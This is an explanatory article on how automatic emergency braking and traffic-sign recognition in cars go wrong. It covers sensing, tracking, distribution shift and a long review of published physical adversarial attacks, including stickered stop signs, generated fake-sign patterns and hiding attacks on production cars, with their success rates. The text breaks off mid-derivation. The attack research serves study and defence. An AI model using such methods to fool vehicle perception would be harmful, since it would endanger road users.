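# Misread stop signs and false emergency braking: how perception errors in cars create traffic risk

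## How a car reads the road and decides to brake

Most new cars can brake without the driver. Cameras and radar measure the road ahead, and software turns the measurements into a list of the vehicles, people and signs in view. Another program brakes if something on the list requires the car to slow or stop. A perception error is a mistake in this list. The software may misread a stop sign as another sign, leave out a stalled car, or report an obstacle where the road is clear. The last error can make the car brake for no reason, which drivers call phantom braking, and put the traffic behind at risk of hitting it.

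The most common of these functions is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted enough. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had it, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes vehicle safety rules and investigates defects. In 2023, NHTSA and the federal truck-safety agency proposed requiring AEB on heavy trucks as well. US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths, and NHTSA cites an estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that AEB halves front-to-rear crashes. The errors therefore come from equipment that also prevents many crashes, and switching it off would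 make those crashes more likely.

### From camera frame to brake pedal

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h towards a stalled car in its lane, with a junction and a stop sign some way beyond. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of self-driving software, divides the driving task into sensing, perception, planning and control, and splits the perception of other road users into detection, tracking and prediction. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a shorter version of the same sequence.

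A camera frame is a grid of colour values, with no record of distances or of where one object ends and the next begins. A neural network (a program whose many internal numbers engineers set by training it on examples) draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "car" or "stop sign", from a list fixed in advance.

Radar sends out radio waves and uses the delay of the echo to measure distance and the shift in its frequency to measure how fast the gap is closing. The stalled car therefore shows up as a solid object at a measured distance, closing at 22 metres per second. Radar gives only a coarse idea of shape, though, and cannot read the lettering on a sign. Many driverless cars also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points.

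Sensor fusion combines the sensors' reports, and designers do it in different ways. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the finished detections. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a late-fusion system for race cars that corrects for the time each detection takes to compute. This correction also matters on ordinary roads, because at 80 km/h a detection that arrives a tenth of a second late is off by more than two metres.

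Another arrangement uses a second sensor only to check what the first has detected. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a small version on a golf cart. The radar detects and tracks a possible obstacle. Software then uses the known placement of the two sensors to project the obstacle's position onto the camera image, and cuts out a small region there. It decides whether the obstacle is real with a simple test of how many edges the region contains. The radar's estimate of the time left before a collision can trigger the brake only if the obstacle passes this test. The camera check can reject a false radar detection, but it can't catch a real obstacle that the radar missed, because the software checks the image only where the radar has detected something.

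One frame is weak evidence, so the next stage links detections over time. Tracking gives each object an identity and keeps it from frame to frame. Stratil and colleagues name the Kalman filter as a widely used tool for this. It works in two steps: the filter predicts where the object should be now, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

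The filter sets K, a weight between 0 and 1, according to how noisy the measurements are compared with its own predictions. If the filter predicts that the stalled car is 100 metres away, the radar measures 102 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 100.6 metres. The effect of a one-frame glitch mostly fades, but a false object that persists for many frames remains, and tracking makes it look steadier than the evidence justifies.

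Some vehicles also compare what they detect with a stored map. The lidar-based driverless system in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) matches traffic signals to stop lines on its map, which helps it determine which signal governs which lane. A vehicle can check stop signs in the same way if its map lists them and is up to date. The driverless system also keeps a grid of free and occupied space around the vehicle, which gives the planner a record of obstacles in addition to the list of classified objects.

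Then comes the prediction of a collision. The basic quantity is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The US safety standard for AEB, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), uses the same relation turned round to work out the gap at which a test run begins:

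gap = time to collision × (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

The standard sets the time to collision at 5 seconds. For a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary one, that gives a distance of 111 metres; if the car ahead is moving at 20 km/h, it gives 83. When two cars are both travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, the formula gives no time to collision because the gap isn't closing, but the rear car is in danger as soon as the front one brakes hard. A usable system therefore also has to estimate the other vehicle's deceleration, and it has to judge whether an object is in the car's path or beside it. The designer chooses how short the time must be, and how certain the detection, before the car brakes.

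A self-driving car predicts how everyone nearby is likely to move, and a planner chooses a path and speed to suit. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that the control stage then turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking, usually with a feedback loop that compares the car's actual motion with the planned motion and corrects the difference. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes a general pipeline in which these commands travel over the car's internal data network to the small computers that operate the brakes and the motor.

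Automatic emergency braking (AEB), as the US standard defines it, responds to an imminent collision, and a roadside stop sign is not in the car's path. A misread sign therefore changes the car's motion only if another function acts on signs or the driver relies on the symbol on the dashboard.

Each stage takes the previous stage's output as correct. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of self-driving perception, calls this a "critical trust assumption" and notes that a perception error can pass through planning and cause sudden braking. Stratil and colleagues note that useful context is also lost when a module passes its boxes and labels to the next.

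Some developers have responded by training a single "end-to-end" network that maps sensor data directly to a planned path. Stratil and colleagues name Wayve and NVIDIA among the companies taking this approach. It removes the boundaries between modules and the intermediate list of objects, which makes the system harder to check. After an unneeded stop in a modular car, an engineer can look up whether the detector reported an obstacle, but an end-to-end car may have no such record.

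### Which functions brake, and who has to watch

The driver does all the driving while automatic emergency braking (AEB) runs in the background. According to NHTSA, AEB warns the driver, brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds braking force if the driver brakes too weakly. Transport Canada notes that drivers can override the braking, for instance by turning the wheel, and that if they switch the system off, it turns back on the next time the car starts.

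Adaptive cruise control is a separate function that the driver switches on. It holds a set speed and slows to keep a chosen gap behind the vehicle ahead, so it brakes routinely. The driver still has to watch the road. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary, states that someone who stops paying attention with adaptive cruise control engaged "still has the role of driver".

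Supervised driving adds automatic steering. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes the usual combination as adaptive cruise control plus lane centering, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. More ambitious versions also handle junctions and turns, and stop signs matter most for these. In every version, the person in the driver's seat must supervise continuously, even when the car seems to need little supervision.

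An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions, and nobody inside has to watch the road while it is engaged. Some systems need a person ready to take over on request. In systems that don't, there may be nobody to press the accelerator when the car stops unnecessarily.

SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). Adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1, and supervised control of both speed and steering is Level 2. Automated driving systems begin at Level 3, where a person must still take over if the system requests it. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within a limited area. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) gives Waymo's robotaxis as the current example. No system had reached Level 5 as of early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide in the Russian newspaper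 Kommersant.

SAE and NHTSA treat AEB differently on this scale. SAE leaves it out because it intervenes only momentarily and never takes over the driving, while NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* puts emergency interventions at Level 0. In both cases, the level depends on which feature is engaged at the time, so the same car can be at Level 0 on one street and Level 2 on the next. SAE also notes that a driving automation system may share hardware and code with the rest of the vehicle. One false obstacle could therefore make either AEB or cruise control brake, and the driver may be unable to tell which one did.

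### Four possible outcomes

Any detector, whether it looks for signs or for obstacles, can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| Outcome | Stop sign | Stalled car |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | A stop sign faces the car and the software reports it | A stalled car blocks the lane and the car brakes |
| False alarm | The software reports a stop sign where none applies | The lane is clear and the car brakes |
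| Miss | A stop sign faces the car and the software does not report it | A stalled car blocks the lane and the car does not brake |
| Correct silence | There is no stop sign and the software reports none | The lane is clear and the car drives on |

A false alarm that makes the car brake is usually called a false activation, and a miss is also called a missed detection. Misclassifying a sign is both a miss and a false alarm. If the software labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, it has missed the stop sign and falsely detected a speed limit sign.

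The number of errors depends on the stage at which they are counted. Tracking often filters out a false alarm that appears in a single camera frame, so it never triggers the brakes. False braking can also occur without a detection error, for example when the detector correctly finds a car parked beside a bend but the prediction stage wrongly places it in the lane.

A detector can be highly accurate and still raise frequent false alarms, because most of the time the car has no reason to brake. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, nearly all of them with no obstacle in the car's path. A detector that errs on one empty frame in 100,000 would still raise about one false alarm per hour of driving, before any filtering. Designers can require stronger evidence before the car brakes, but this makes misses more likely. Misses are also harder to discover, because a driver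 who stops at a stop sign may not notice that the car failed to detect it, whereas hard braking on an empty road is obvious immediately.

### What the training examples covered

A neural network learns to recognise stop signs from labelled pictures. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Engineers then measure its accuracy on pictures they held back, which normally come from the same collection as the training pictures. The training distribution is the underlying pattern of which kinds of scene appear in that collection and how often. If most of the pictures show clean signs in daylight, a high score means that the network does well on that kind of picture.

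An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data the network was trained on, so the network's measured accuracy is weak evidence that its answer is correct. Researchers call the wider mismatch between training data and real-world data a distribution shift, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) sorts it into two main types.

In a covariate shift, familiar things change in appearance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A stop sign has different contrast and brightness at night, but it is still a stop sign. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names lighting and weather as the causes of this shift in driving. P(x), the probability of meeting a given image x, changes, while P(y | x), the probability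 that the right label for that image is y, stays the same.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes a semantic shift as the appearance of classes that the training set did not contain. A toppled crane on the road would probably qualify. Specialists who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs mostly have this type of shift in mind, and some reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for it. The broader use of the term also covers the night-time sign.

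The boundary between inputs inside and outside the training distribution is blurred in practice. A training set may contain a handful of snow-covered signs among a million clean ones, so such signs are rare but not absent. Networks often handle scenes they never trained on, and they also get ordinary scenes wrong, so an error on the road does not prove that the input was out of distribution. Some errors do not involve a learned model at all, because they begin in the sensor or in the calculation of the predicted path.

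### Where errors enter the chain

- The sensor delivers a poor measurement, as when low sun washes out the camera image, or a sound one that invites misreading, such as a strong radar echo from something harmless.
- The detector overlooks an object, finds one that isn't there, or gives a real one the wrong class.
- Fusion pairs a radar return with the wrong object in the image, or combines reports from different moments.
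- Tracking keeps a false object alive or drops a real one.
- The map is out of date, or the software ties a sign to the wrong road.
- The prediction puts a correctly detected object in the car's path when it lies beside it.
- The rule for braking asks for too little evidence, or too much.

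## How an image classifier misreads a stop sign

A detector can locate a stop sign correctly and still give it the wrong class. The class is chosen by a classifier, a network that takes a small picture and returns one label from a fixed list. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that early deep-learning systems for traffic sign recognition first located the signs and then gave each one a label from such a list. Newer methods also interpret the text on a sign and the scene around it, but the basic classifier is the clearest example of how the error arises.

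### From pixels to probabilities

Suppose the software cuts the sign out of the camera frame and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 3,072 numbers. The first layer of the network slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies each grid's weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that turns negative results into zero. One grid might give high values along a border between red and white, another along diagonal edges. The next layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's results, so their values depend on larger pieces of the image, such as a corner of the octagon or part of a letter. The last layer computes a score for each class by adding up these results with a separate set of weights.

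The classifier learns these features during training rather than having them chosen by hand. Training adjusts the weights to get the labels right, so the classifier can use any pattern that helps, whether or not a driver would notice it.

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of a class = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

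A hypothetical classifier with three classes (stop, yield and speed limit 45) gives a clean stop sign scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Raising e (about 2.718) to these powers gives 54.60, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 58.97, so the probability of "stop" is 54.60 / 58.97, or 93 percent.

Now suppose something on the sign, perhaps a shadow, changes the scores to 2.0 for "stop", 1.0 for "yield" and 2.6 for "speed limit 45". These convert to 31, 12 and 57 percent. The top label is now "speed limit 45", although the scores still contain considerable evidence for a stop sign. If the next stage receives only the top label, it cannot use that evidence.

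In the third case, the box contains a red advertising panel and no sign. The scores are 5, 1 and 1, and softmax gives "stop" 96 percent, more than the real sign got. The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −1, −5 and −5 would also give 96 percent, though all three are low. A model like this, which can only assign classes from a fixed list, is called a closed-set classifier. Softmax divides the full 100 percent among those classes whatever the picture shows.

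Some detectors have a "background" class, which helps them recognize the kinds of background in the training pictures. An unfamiliar object may still look more like a stop sign than like any of those backgrounds, so researchers also work on separate methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

A softmax figure of 93 percent also doesn't mean that 93 out of 100 such answers are correct; the actual share has to be measured. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a study of sign classifiers in bad weather, uses the expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.

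### Small and blurred signs

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of sign classifiers. It compares 19 networks on about 1.27 million images in 454 categories, drawn from existing collections and the internet. All the images are close crops, so the test doesn't measure how well the networks find a sign. The table gives the percentage of images that four of the networks labelled correctly. ResNet50 is a standard image network, MobileNetV3 is a small one for devices with little computing power, and ConvNeXt is a more modern design. CLIP matches images with written descriptions.

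| Network | Whole test set | Crops under 30 × 30 pixels | Rarest signs | Held-out regions and collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.6 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 89.0 |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.7 | 87.9 | 80.9 | 89.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 91.4 |
| CLIP | 95.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.5 |

A sign appears smaller in the image when it is further away. On crops under 30 by 30 pixels, ResNet50's error rate rises from 7.4 to 12.3 percent. The small crops are not the same signs photographed from further away, so differences other than size may also affect the error rate.

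Thirty pixels is a realistic width for a stop sign in a camera image. If a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, a sign 76 centimetres wide covers 30 pixels at about 42 metres. A car travelling at 80 km/h that brakes at a comfortable 3.5 metres per second squared needs about 70 metres to stop, and at that distance the sign is only 18 pixels wide. A car with this camera has to brake hard if it waits for a clear view of the sign, though a camera with a narrower view would give a larger image.

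Movement blurs what detail a photo of a sign contains. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026), which tests a model that answers questions about traffic scenes, includes a picture of a circular sign above a road at night, with streetlight glare and horizontal motion blur. The researchers had marked the sign's position, so the model did not have to search for it, but it still wrongly answered "No restriction". One picture gives no error rate, although the paper describes the pattern as common for signs photographed at speed.

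### Leaves, snow and shadow

A branch in front of a sign hides part of its outline or lettering. For *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025), volunteers took 5,746 pictures of 26 kinds of sign on real streets, some fully visible and some partly hidden. Among the fully visible signs, one class has 892 pictures and another has only one. Among the partly hidden signs, the classes range from 7 pictures to 1,243. Average accuracy across all the pictures would therefore depend mostly on a few common signs.

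Whether a leaf on a sign causes a misreading depends on the leaf and the sign. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) deliberately placed images of single leaves on signs and tested a small classifier for US signs. With a maple leaf, the classifier labeled a stop sign as a pedestrian crossing, at 59 percent confidence. It still labeled the stop sign correctly with an oak leaf, at 65 percent, and with a poplar leaf, at 88 percent. It labeled a yield sign correctly with all three leaves and a right-turn sign incorrectly with all three. The study looked for placements that caused errors, so its results show that a leaf can cause a misreading, but not how often fallen leaves do.

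More surprisingly, the system tested in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) missed fewer signs in heavy snow than in clear weather. The system follows signs from frame to frame, and its miss ratio on data from more than 60 countries was 0.27 percent in heavy snow, 0.34 percent in moderate rain and 0.52 percent in clear weather. Slower driving is probably part of the reason. The paper uses it to explain good results at night and in towns, where the camera gets more frames of each sign and the tracker has more chances to recover a detection that briefly fails. Snow in the air is also a different problem from snow stuck to the face of a sign. The miss ratio counts signs that the system failed to detect, so it may not include signs that the system detected but misclassified.

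In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) added a simulated shadow to image sequences of German traffic signs, as a passing camera would record them. The shadow kept its shape and darkness but changed size from frame to frame. They used an optimiser to choose shadows that would cause errors. Between 52.3 and 87.5 percent of sequences were misclassified, depending on how many frames had to be wrong for a sequence to count. Ordinary tree shadows would cause fewer errors on average, because they aren't chosen to mislead a classifier.

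### Glare, darkness and wear

A change in brightness can make a classifier misread a sign even when the whole sign is in view. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 work on making networks withstand altered inputs, tested this on the ten largest classes of a German sign collection, split into dark night-time pictures and bright daytime ones. Ordinary classifiers faced with the change in brightness got only about 50 percent right. Adding artificially brightened versions of the dark pictures to the training data raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percent.

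Traffic signs reflect headlights back towards the car, which makes them stand out against a dark background, according to the multi-country study. A network trained on plenty of night-time signs can do well on them. The 50 percent figure is the result of covariate shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is tested on, rather than of darkness alone.

Direct glare is harder to quantify. GLARE, a public dataset released in 2023, contains photographs of 41 classes of sign in sun glare. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found that the bright area in GLARE's images is mostly in the sky, not on the sign. A network could therefore score well on GLARE and still fail on a sign that the sun has washed out.

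A classifier can also miss a sign altogether. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a test on about 35 minutes of driving through construction zones, using a system set up to report a speed limit sign only when the evidence was good. The system recognised 21 of 39 signs (53.85 percent), and the paper attributes the misses to unstable predictions in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog. It never gave a wrong speed, and it raised one false alarm. If the developers had required less evidence, the same poor images would have led to more wrong speeds. In nine of the ten clips, the system caught a speed limit by its first or second appearance, so the low recognition rate matters less on a road where signs repeat than at a junction, which usually has one stop sign.

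There is less evidence on dirt, fading and graffiti. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) catalogues damage, from sun-bleached colours to dents and bent frames, to help road authorities find signs that need replacing. It doesn't measure how the damage affects a car's classifier. Images of damaged signs are also scarce. Of the 706 in the paper's training set, the researchers collected 89 themselves and made 300 by adding artificial damage.

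*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) tests classifiers on simulated peeling paint, corrosion and dirt. Its method learns what real damage looks like from pictures of damaged signs, then searches for realistic variations that cause errors. The paper reports success both in digital images and on physical signs. Natural-looking damage can therefore cause a classifier to misread a sign, but these results don't show how many of the faded signs on real roads would do so.

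### Foreign and rare designs

Even a clean, close, well-lit sign can look unlike the training pictures if it comes from a country that draws it differently. To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues retrained their networks ten times. Each time, they left out one collection of images and, if it came from a particular region, all other images from that region. They then tested the network on the left-out collection.

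ResNet50 averaged 89.0 percent, against 92.6 percent on the ordinary test, but its scores varied widely between collections. It got 84.6 percent of the Polish signs and 85.0 percent of the Slovenian signs right, compared with 94.9 percent of the German and 95.1 percent of the Belgian, both above its ordinary score. The collections differ in difficulty, so the gap of 3.6 points is only a rough measure of how much accuracy drops in an unfamiliar region. Training on a million pictures from the rest of the world also prepares a model much better for a new region than training on a single country does.

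Accuracy falls further on rare signs. In categories with fewer than 40 test images, which also had few training images, ResNet50 was 83.8 percent accurate. MobileNetV3 matches ResNet50 on the whole test set but was only 80.9 percent accurate in these categories, misreading almost one rare sign in five. Overall accuracy does not show this difference because rare signs make up so few of the test images. Small networks like MobileNetV3 are attractive for cars, where computing power is limited.

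CLIP did best under almost every condition, and Zhao and colleagues credit its training on images paired with text. It also needed training on signs. It identified only 6.6 percent of the signs when it had just its general training and the names of the 454 categories. Even the best network in this comparison can only choose from those categories, so if a country introduces a sign that isn't among them, the classifier will get it wrong every time, possibly with high confidence.

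### Stickered stop signs

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misreads it but a person does not. Early examples were digital images with changes too faint to see. On a road, faint changes disappear in the camera's noise, and the view of the sign shifts constantly as the car approaches, so it was unclear whether altering a physical sign could also fool a model.

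In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) set out to show that altering a stop sign could make a classifier misread it. They built two classifiers and had full access to both. The first covered 17 kinds of US sign and was 91 percent accurate. The second was trained on German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German stop signs, and was 95.7 percent accurate. The researchers covered the whole stop sign with a poster or added black and white stickers that a passer-by might take for graffiti. They tried to make the first classifier read the sign as speed limit 45 and the second read it as speed limit 80.

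In the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by test, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and moved at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the wrong answer the researchers intended.

| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory photographs | Drive-by frames |
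|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The US classifier labeled unaltered signs correctly in every baseline test, so the alterations caused the errors. The samples are small, with only 15 photographs for each laboratory figure. The classifier also made some of the errors by a small margin. At 5 feet and a 45-degree angle, it assigned the stickered sign 37 percent for speed limit 45 and 31 percent for stop, much like the second case in the softmax example.

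The objection to this work was that a car's camera sees a sign from changing distances and angles. In the same month, July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) independently reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes undo most printed attacks. They printed altered stop signs on paper and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half, to imitate a full-size sign at several metres. For one type of alteration, the detector found the altered signs 45 percent as often as clean ones at the shorter distance and 96 percent as often at the longer one. They also drove a car towards printed signs. The detector rarely got one wrong, and in the single clear case it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They argued that a majority vote over the frames would give the car the right answer.

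Their own figures limit that conclusion. The detector found only 28 percent of the clean signs at the longer distance, so the alterations had few detections to prevent. One alteration designed to fool a classifier was more effective from further away. The methods were also older, and none was designed to work across many views, as the stickers were.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) replied to the sticker experiments in October by testing two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues explained that fooling a classifier differs from fooling a detector. In the sticker experiments, a person had cropped every image closely around the sign before the classifier received it, which removes much of the effect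 of distance and angle. A detector has to find its own box and never places it exactly, so the pattern arrives shifted and rescaled. It also uses the sign's surroundings and more than the 32 by 32 pixels of the two classifiers. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown that detectors could be fooled, not that they were immune.

Eykholt and colleagues gave a partial answer in a later version of their paper. When they cropped the images at random instead of by hand, the US classifier still gave the intended wrong label 70 percent of the time, and a wrong label of any kind 90 percent of the time. They also reported that an improved version of the method had fooled the YOLO detector, which needs no cropping. In December, Lu's group published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), which reported physical examples of the kind the group had found no evidence for two months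 earlier. The point about detectors was a sound criticism of the original experiment, but after these results it was no longer a reason not to worry.

### Patterns that people do not take for signs

Later research produced the opposite error, in which a detector reports a sign that isn't there. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used image-generating models to make pictures that look like street art or advertising but that detectors report as a stop sign or a 5 km/h limit. They filmed the printed pictures from up to 30 metres away, at different angles and in different light. On average, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3 percent of cases. The stop sign version worked in 85.4 percent of cases on sunny days and 47.8 percent at night, while the speed limit version stayed above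 96 percent in all light conditions.

The patterns also worked on detectors that were not used to design them, which had long been in doubt for such attacks. In outdoor tests on a sunny day, the false stop sign fooled six other detectors between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the detector. The lowest rate was for a version of YOLO that reported the sign every time within 10 metres but only 17 percent of the time beyond 25 metres. Distance therefore still gives some protection, but the amount varies by detector.

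Whether a car responded to a pattern depended on detection range. In a driving simulation, the car stopped for the new pattern in all ten runs but never for three older patterns. The detector picked up one of the older patterns only at short range, too late to affect the car's driving. In another test, the sign displays of two production cars also showed false signs.

Of 121 volunteers, 21 percent thought the picture contained a real sign, compared with 90 percent for a genuine stop sign. But only 41 percent thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many people would find such a picture odd.

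### What natural and deliberate errors have in common

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues is relevant to why people and networks classify stop signs differently. They generated pictures of stop signs with one feature missing, then with all of them missing, and compared 100 people's answers with a detector's.

| Missing feature | People who recognised a stop sign | Pictures the detector reported as a stop sign |
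|---|---|---|
| Octagonal shape | 35% | 62% |
| Red colour | 28% | 69% |
| Lettering | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All of these | 16% | 54% |

When only one feature was removed, people did worst without the word STOP. The detector did best in that case, and worst when the shape or the colour was missing. With all the features removed, it still reported a stop sign in more than half the pictures. There were only three pictures of each kind, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2024) found something similar on a larger scale in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*. Detectors recognised 32 percent of generated stop signs even though the image generator had been instructed to leave out all these features. The detectors must have responded to some other regularity in the pictures that people don't notice.

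This reliance on other cues underlies both the deliberate errors and the natural ones. *MoireDB* (2025), a paper on making image classifiers more robust, notes that noise, blur and simulated weather considerably reduce networks' accuracy but leave people's high. A person who can make out "ST P" behind a branch fills in the missing letter. A network that depends on the red border and the corners may fail to recognize the sign if the branch covers them, and a sticker can exploit the same dependence. These features give correct answers on thousands of ordinary signs, but they fail under different conditions from those that make people misread a sign.

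Adversarial errors and errors from ordinary conditions differ in how often they occur. Somebody has to make an adversarial sign and put it up, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens on public roads. Rain, low sun and overgrown branches occur on their own, and the construction-zone system missed 18 of 39 signs that nobody had tampered with. Attack success rates can't serve as estimates of everyday risk, because they come from inputs that researchers selected for causing errors.

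Ordinary errors and those caused by stickers also differ in how long they last as a car approaches. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 percent of frames, always with the same wrong label, and that the errors are independent. A majority vote over nine frames is then wrong about 2 percent of the time. If stickers make the classifier wrong in 85 percent of frames, as in the drive-by test, the vote is wrong about 99 percent of the time. In their July paper, Lu and colleagues described ordinary detector errors as "quite random" and adversarial effects as "quite consistent", and used the difference to tell them apart.

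That rule works for a passing reflection or a moment of motion blur, but not for a faded sign, a branch that has grown across one, or a design missing from the training pictures. These problems affect every frame and remain for the next car. Because the frames then share the same error, a vote among them will usually confirm it, unless the view improves as the car approaches or the car can check another source, such as an up-to-date map.

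## Sign errors in cars on public roads

A misread sign affects a car's motion only if the driver or another function acts on it, and a wrong label on a single camera frame may never lead to such an action. Success rates for single frames, like those from the sticker experiments, therefore predict a car's behavior poorly, and measuring that behavior requires testing the whole car.

### Altered signs in front of production cars

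Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran such a test on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they listed five models without saying which four they tested. The five were the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car displays only stop signs, two display only speed limits, and one displays both, so there were five functions to test.

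The researchers used hiding attacks, their term for altered signs meant to make the car miss a real sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested whether the same patterns worked on the cars. They rebuilt three published methods: RP2, from the group behind the stickered stop signs, and the later SIB and FTE. Three methods, two detectors and five functions give 30 combinations.

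The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove towards it at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or while passing a 25 mph sign.

All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign and two hid it in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67 percent. The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average of 51.6 percent against detectors other than those used to design the patterns. The last column of the table gives the result of a separate test, in which the researchers waited until the car had detected a sign and then hid the sign for a minute.

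| Car | Function | Combinations that hid the sign | Car still remembered a sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Both successes were against car 2's stop sign function, and neither method worked on its speed limit function. Success on research detectors also predicted success on cars poorly. In the original work, RP2 had fooled unfamiliar detectors only 18.9 percent of the time, yet one version of it fooled car 2 in every run. FTE had fooled unfamiliar detectors 89.8 percent of the time but fooled none of the cars.

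The researchers tested each of the 28 combinations only three times. At the 95 percent confidence level, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent for any single combination, although 84 failures in 84 runs make a high general rate very unlikely. The low speed also made the attacks harder, because it gave the software far more chances to recognise the sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with a little over two seconds at 30 mph. The researchers also recorded only what the car displayed, not whether it braked.

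Wang and colleagues estimate that their result applies to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every vehicle sold by the five brands, including the brand they didn't test, and treats one model as representative of each brand.

### How remembering a sign changes the odds

Spatial memorization keeps a recognised sign in force until the car has passed it, even if later frames do not show it. Ordinary tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds after the last detection. Wang and colleagues tested for spatial memorization by parking each car, showing it a sign for one or three seconds, and hiding the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had stood. In three of the four cars, the display behaved as if the sign were still there, and only at that spot did the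 stop symbol go out or a new speed limit appear.

The design is reasonable because a lorry may block the camera's view of a stop sign just before the junction, and the driver still has to stop. But the design treats the two kinds of error very differently.

Take the simplest version, in which one frame is enough to store a sign. Let m be the probability that a frame misses a real sign, and n the number of frames in which the sign is in view. The car loses the sign only if every frame misses it:

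probability of losing a real sign = m^n

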